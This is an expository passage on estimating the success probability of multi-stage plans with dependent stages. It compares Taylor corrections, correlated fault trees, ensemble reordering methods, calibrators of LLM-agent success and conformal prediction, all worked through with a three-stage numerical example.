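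A planner with such records can simulate from them directly by bootstrapping, or drawing from the records at random with replacement. Simm, Proppe and Reiher (2017), in *Error Assessment of Computational Models in Chemistry*, recommend the bootstrap for estimating how uncertain a model's parameters are. The planner must draw complete occasions, because combining the first stage of one with the second stage of another destroys the dependence between the stages. She also needs enough occasions. When Simm and colleagues ranked twelve approximate methods for predicting a property of iron compounds, the ranking was very sensitive to the sample with 5 data points, still quite sensitive with 40, and became stable only with about 1,000.

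Rerunning the process itself, where possible, removes the need for a model of the dependence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes labelling the intermediate steps of a language model's solution by continuing from each step many times and recording how often the continuations succeed. With 20 continuations, the standard error of the success rate can be as high as 0.11, and the method works only if the environment can return to an earlier state.

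### Second-order Taylor correction

A planner who knows only means, variances and covariances can approximate the average of a function $f$ of several uncertain quantities $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\approx f(\mu)+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(\mu)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

Here the quantities are the three stages' success rates, and $f$ is their product. The second derivative with respect to any single rate is zero, and the one with respect to two different rates is the third rate, whose mean is 0.8. The three rates are always equal, so the covariance of each pair is the variance of the rate, $0.15^2=0.0225$. The correction is $3\times0.8\times0.0225=0.054$, and the corrected estimate is $0.512+0.054=0.566$. If the rates were just as uncertain but independent, the covariances and the correction would both be zero.

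The estimate is exact here because the product has only three factors and the two possible rates lie symmetrically around their mean. It is slightly off when the distribution is lopsided. For example, if the rate is 0.85 on 90% of occasions and 0.35 on the rest, the mean and variance are the same as before, so the corrected estimate is still 0.566, but the true chance is 0.557.

The errors are larger for long plans. With 20 such stages and the original two rates, the product rule gives 0.012 and the corrected estimate is 0.089, but the true chance of success is 0.179. The corrected estimate is too low because the correction uses only the curvature at the mean rate of 0.8, while nearly all the successes come from the good occasions, when the rate is 0.95.

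The second-order correction can fail completely for functions that grow exponentially. Simm and colleagues note that an error of 30 kJ/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the calculated reaction rate by a factor of $10^5$. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the second-order correction at room temperature would multiply the rate by 74, but the exact average would be more than $10^{31}$ times the original rate. An average that large depends on errors in the extreme tail of the normal distribution, where no chemist has measured them. A chemist would find a range of plausible rates more useful than any average.

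### Correlations and intervals in fault trees

Engineers use a fault tree to trace a system's failure back to its components through AND and OR gates. They usually multiply probabilities at each AND gate. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) replaces the multiplication with a formula for two events that adds a term for their correlation.

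The formula can return impossible results when the user enters a correlation outside the limits that the two probabilities set. For events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the limits are −0.327 and 0.763, and a correlation of −1 gives a joint probability of −0.123. When the correlation is outside the limits, the gate returns the nearer Fréchet bound. The probability for an OR gate is one minus the AND-gate probability for the opposite events, so any fault tree can use the same rule.

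The inputs can also be intervals. The joint probability never falls when either probability or the correlation rises, so the lowest input values give its lower limit and the highest give its upper limit. Suppose the planner believes that the correlation at each gate is between 0 and 0.3. The probability that the first two stages both succeed is then between 0.64 and 0.688, and the probability that all three succeed is between 0.512 and 0.606. If she allows every correlation from −1 to 1, the limits for all three stages are again the Fréchet bounds of 0.4 and 0.8. Neither range settles whether to pay 54. At a cost of 50, the narrower range would be enough to justify going ahead, but the wider one would not.

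She also has to enter the right correlation at each gate. If she enters the measured 0.14 at both gates, she gets 0.557, which is slightly too low. The second gate combines the third stage with the event that the first two both succeeded, and the correlation between these is 0.19.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues applied the method to a textbook example, a pressure tank system. The system fails if the tank or a certain relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with another part of the control circuit. They allowed for uncertainty in each component's failure probability and compared three assumptions about dependence between the failures. In a second version, they described the relays by confidence limits from small test samples and asked how likely the system was to meet a limit of one failure in 10,000.

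| Dependence between failures | Chance of failure, per 100,000 | Probability that the tank meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 to 4.05 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Partly known | 2.95 to 6.55 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Unknown | 2.50 to 19.05 | 0 to 1 |

Almost all of the differences at the upper end come from the AND gate at the pressure switch. If failures are independent, the switch and another part fail together about twice in 100 million, which is negligible. A correlation of 0.15 adds 2.5 per 100,000 to the upper limit. If the dependence is unknown, the joint failure can be as likely as the switch failure itself, up to 15 per 100,000.

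Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also distinguish dependence between events from dependence between an analyst's uncertainties about the events' probabilities. The three-stage plan has only the second kind, because its stages are independent once their rate is known. An analyst who correctly finds that no stage affects another and enters a correlation of zero still gets 0.512 unless she also links the uncertain rates. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues write that analysts generally assume such uncertainties are independent and that few have addressed the problem, although the nuclear engineers' state-of-knowledge correlation is an example of this second kind of dependence.

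### Reordering samples after recalibration

In weather forecasting, repeated runs of a model already contain dependence between places and quantities, but they also have systematic errors. Forecasters therefore correct the distribution of each quantity at each place separately. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) explains that these separate corrections lose the dependence, which forecasters must then restore.

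Reordering methods first draw as many values from each corrected distribution as there are rows in a template, which is a table of related values for the same quantities. They then rearrange each quantity's values so that their ranks match the ranks in the template. For example, if the template's highest temperatures for two towns are both in the third row, the highest corrected temperatures for both towns go in the third row of the new forecast. Reordering doesn't change any value, so each quantity keeps its calibrated distribution.

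According to *COBASE* (2025), the best-known methods share these steps and differ only in the template. The Schaake shuffle, from 2004, uses weather observations from randomly selected past dates, and a later variant uses observations from past dates on which the forecasts resembled today's. Ensemble copula coupling uses the uncorrected model runs. A copula describes mathematically how quantities vary together, separate from their individual distributions.

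The planner could apply ensemble copula coupling if she had a simulation that gave a success rate for every stage in each run. Suppose she has four runs whose rates are too high, and she corrects each stage separately, so that its four values become 0.95 twice and 0.65 twice:

| Run | Simulated rates, stages 1, 2 and 3 | Corrected values in random order | Corrected values after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
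| A | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| B | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| C | 0.90, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| D | 0.87, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Average product | | 0.509 | 0.566 |

The simulated rates were wrong, but their ranks were informative because runs A and B had the higher rates at every stage. If the differences between runs had been pure noise, reordering would have given 0.512 on average.

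The Schaake shuffle doesn't rely on the model's ranks, but *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) points out that the standard version doesn't adjust the dependence to the current state of the atmosphere. Two towns may have similar temperatures in most weather but very different ones when a front lies between them. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) proposed taking the dependence from the model runs for the same reason. Comparisons have often found that the Schaake shuffle and ensemble copula coupling perform about equally well.

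The number of rows in the template limits all these methods. With 50 rows, each combination has a weight of 2%, so the reordered forecast can't give a reliable probability for a joint event that happens on one occasion in 500.

### Calibrating the final result directly

The planner could also ignore the stages and count how often complete attempts have succeeded. That share estimates the true success rate, 0.566, whatever the cause of the dependence between the stages. She would need about 380 attempts to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

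She can do better if something observable, such as the price of materials, distinguishes good occasions from bad ones. A calibrator trained on past attempts could then forecast 0.857 for good occasions and 0.275 for bad ones. She would make an attempt only on good occasions and gain 15.9 per occasion on average instead of 2.6.

Developers of language-model agents now train calibrators of this kind on whole runs, often called trajectories. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* computes 48 features from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote, such as how they changed from step to step and how low they were at the end. A logistic regression, trained on runs marked as successes or failures, turns the features into a chance of success. These results compare the version that selects the most useful features with the agent's own stated confidence:

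| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, trained | Ranking quality, stated | Ranking quality, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, the calibrator removed nearly all of the calibration error but separated successes from failures only slightly better than the agent had.

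A calibrator trained on one type of task may fail on another. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Calibrators transferred well between similar tasks, however. One trained on SimpleQA had a slightly lower error on HotpotQA's multi-article questions than one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.070 against 0.082). A calibrator trained on seven other sets of tasks had a lower error on GAIA than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but the one trained on GAIA had a better Brier score and ranking quality. The outcome labels were imperfect, since another language model assigned them and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

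Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked at a model's internal activations at the points where it chose its actions. They tested three small open models on command-line, database and programming tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task, a predictor based on internal activations had the best Brier score and ranking quality.

In some of these tests, a worse method had the lower calibration error. On programming tasks with the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a predictor based on average word probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002, against 0.040 for the predictor based on activations at the actions. But the first predictor's ranking quality was 0.52, against 0.78 for the second, and its Brier score of 0.230 was no better than that of always forecasting the average success rate of 36%.

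The calibrators in both papers need a finished run, so they can help someone decide whether to accept the agent's work but not whether to let it start. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains the agent to state, at every step, its chance of eventual success. Training runs several attempts at each task and rewards each stated confidence $c$ by $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of success. On the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, training a small model this way cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

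In a separate experiment on recorded runs, ranking quality improved in three environments, but a simple baseline did better in two of them:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

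After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and output length could explain, the remaining confidence still had a ranking quality of 0.63 to 0.81, so the training added some information beyond those two factors. Most of the gain came from distinguishing tasks that the agent would fail (the plan's bad occasions) from tasks it would complete. Distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task was harder.

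A simple rule for combining the steps' scores may make training on outcomes unnecessary, but the choice of rule matters greatly. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested such rules with five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent used software tools, mostly for customer service. In one case, averaging a word-probability score over the steps gave a ranking quality of 0.73, while the first step's score alone gave 0.23, much worse than guessing. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 were worse than guessing.

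They also ran the agent three more times on each task and measured how well the runs agreed. These measures were often the best predictors of success, but an agent can fail the same way every time. For one model that completed only 11% of its tasks, a measure of whether the runs reached the same result had a ranking quality of 0.34.

For each family of methods, Bouchard and Chauhan average the best score it achieved for each model and task. The averages are 0.71 for agreement between the actions taken, 0.69 for the model's judgement of its own run, and 0.63 for word probabilities. Choosing the best of many noisy scores after seeing the results is subject to the optimizer's curse, so all of these averages are probably too high. Bouchard and Chauhan advise testing a method on the model and tasks it is intended for.

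When several agents work in sequence, a developer can calibrate the confidence that each passes to the next. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) takes this approach because the next agent acts on that confidence automatically, so a miscalibrated value can bias everything that follows. But each value concerns only one agent's answer to its own subtask, so an agent that multiplied the values it received would still make the planner's mistake.

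### Conformal prediction for combined results

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Suppose a planner wants 90% coverage and has 99 past cases that the prediction model was not trained on. She scores each case by how badly the model predicted the true answer, and takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

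If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with at least 90% probability. The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so coverage may be higher for some kinds of case and lower for others. The sets also don't indicate how likely each answer in them is.

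Coverage of the whole can be lower than coverage of each part. Suppose the planner predicts "success" for all three stages. Each of these one-answer sets is right 80% of the time, but all three are right together only 56.6% of the time. In general, 80% coverage for each of three parts guarantees only 40% for the whole. This lower Fréchet bound comes from adding the parts' chances of error (the union bound) and subtracting the total from 100%. With 90% coverage for each part, the guarantee is 70%.

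The standard fix is to divide the permitted error among the parts. To cover three parts together 90% of the time, this method must cover each one 96.7% of the time. This makes the sets useless for the planner's stages, because the only set that covers a stage more than 80% of the time is "success or failure". The method also needs more data as the number of parts grows. With 20 parts, each set may miss only once in 200 cases, and with fewer than 199 past cases the procedure sets an infinite threshold and includes every answer.

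For totals, the union bound is usually too pessimistic because errors in the parts can cancel. If three stages of a project have independent, normally distributed cost errors, adding up their 90% intervals gives an interval that contains the total cost 99.6% of the time. If the errors always moved together, it would contain the total 90% of the time. *Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (2024) splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, predicts an interval for each and adds them up. The paper proves only the union bound for the sum, but it doesn't widen the intervals to compensate because observed coverage was already above the target.

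When several sets are for the same answer, they can be combined by majority vote. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers keeping the answers that appear in more than half of the sets. If each set misses the truth 10% of the time, then on average 10% of the sets miss it, so the chance that at least half of them miss it is at most 20%. The majority vote therefore has at least 80% coverage, however many sets there are.

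A more efficient way to cover several parts at once is to treat them as a single case. The planner can score each of 99 past occasions by the worst of its three stage scores and use the 90th smallest of these as the threshold. On a new occasion, all three stage scores will be at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, however the stages depend on one another. If the stages tend to go wrong together, the threshold is lower than the union bound would require, and the sets are smaller. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) similarly calibrates the coverage of a complete structured output instead of combining guarantees for its parts. Each new combination of parts needs its own past cases.

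### Which route to take

Propagation can be used for questions that nobody anticipated when collecting the data, but its accuracy depends on the model of dependence. Direct calibration requires no such model, but it requires outcomes for each new question. The three-stage plan shows the difference. The last column assumes that the planner has recorded only whether each complete attempt succeeded.

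| Question | Product rule | Propagation with the right model | Answer from past attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three stages succeed | 0.512 | 0.566 | yes |
| Chance that at least two succeed | 0.896 | 0.856 | no |
| Chance of success with a fourth stage | 0.410 | 0.497 | no |
| Chance of success if 70% of occasions become bad | 0.405 | 0.449 | no |
| Chance of success if a specialist guarantees the second stage | 0.640 | 0.663 | no |

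If she recorded the result of each stage, she could also answer the second question from the records. The other questions concern plans or conditions that have not yet occurred.

Suppose the specialist charges 10. By the product rule, the improvement is $0.640-0.512=0.128$, worth 12.8, so the planner would hire him. The true improvement is 0.0965, worth 9.65, because the specialist matters less on good occasions, when the second stage would probably have succeeded anyway. Knowing that the original plan succeeds with probability 0.566 doesn't tell her whether to hire him. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes a similar point about interrupting an agent. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but in one a clarifying question would fix the problem, and in the other it is too late. The chance of failure alone therefore doesn't show whether to intervene, and records of uninterrupted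 runs don't include the outcomes of interventions.

Direct calibration is safer when the same question recurs and its outcome soon becomes known. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* suggests that with enough labelled runs, fitting a calibrator to whole trajectories may be better than estimating each step's conditional probability, since few runs reach the late steps without an error.

The planner can also combine the two by propagating with her best model and then correcting the result using whatever complete attempts she has. With 100 attempts, the standard error of the success rate is about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.566 from 0.512 but small enough to rule out a model that gives 0.4 or 0.8.
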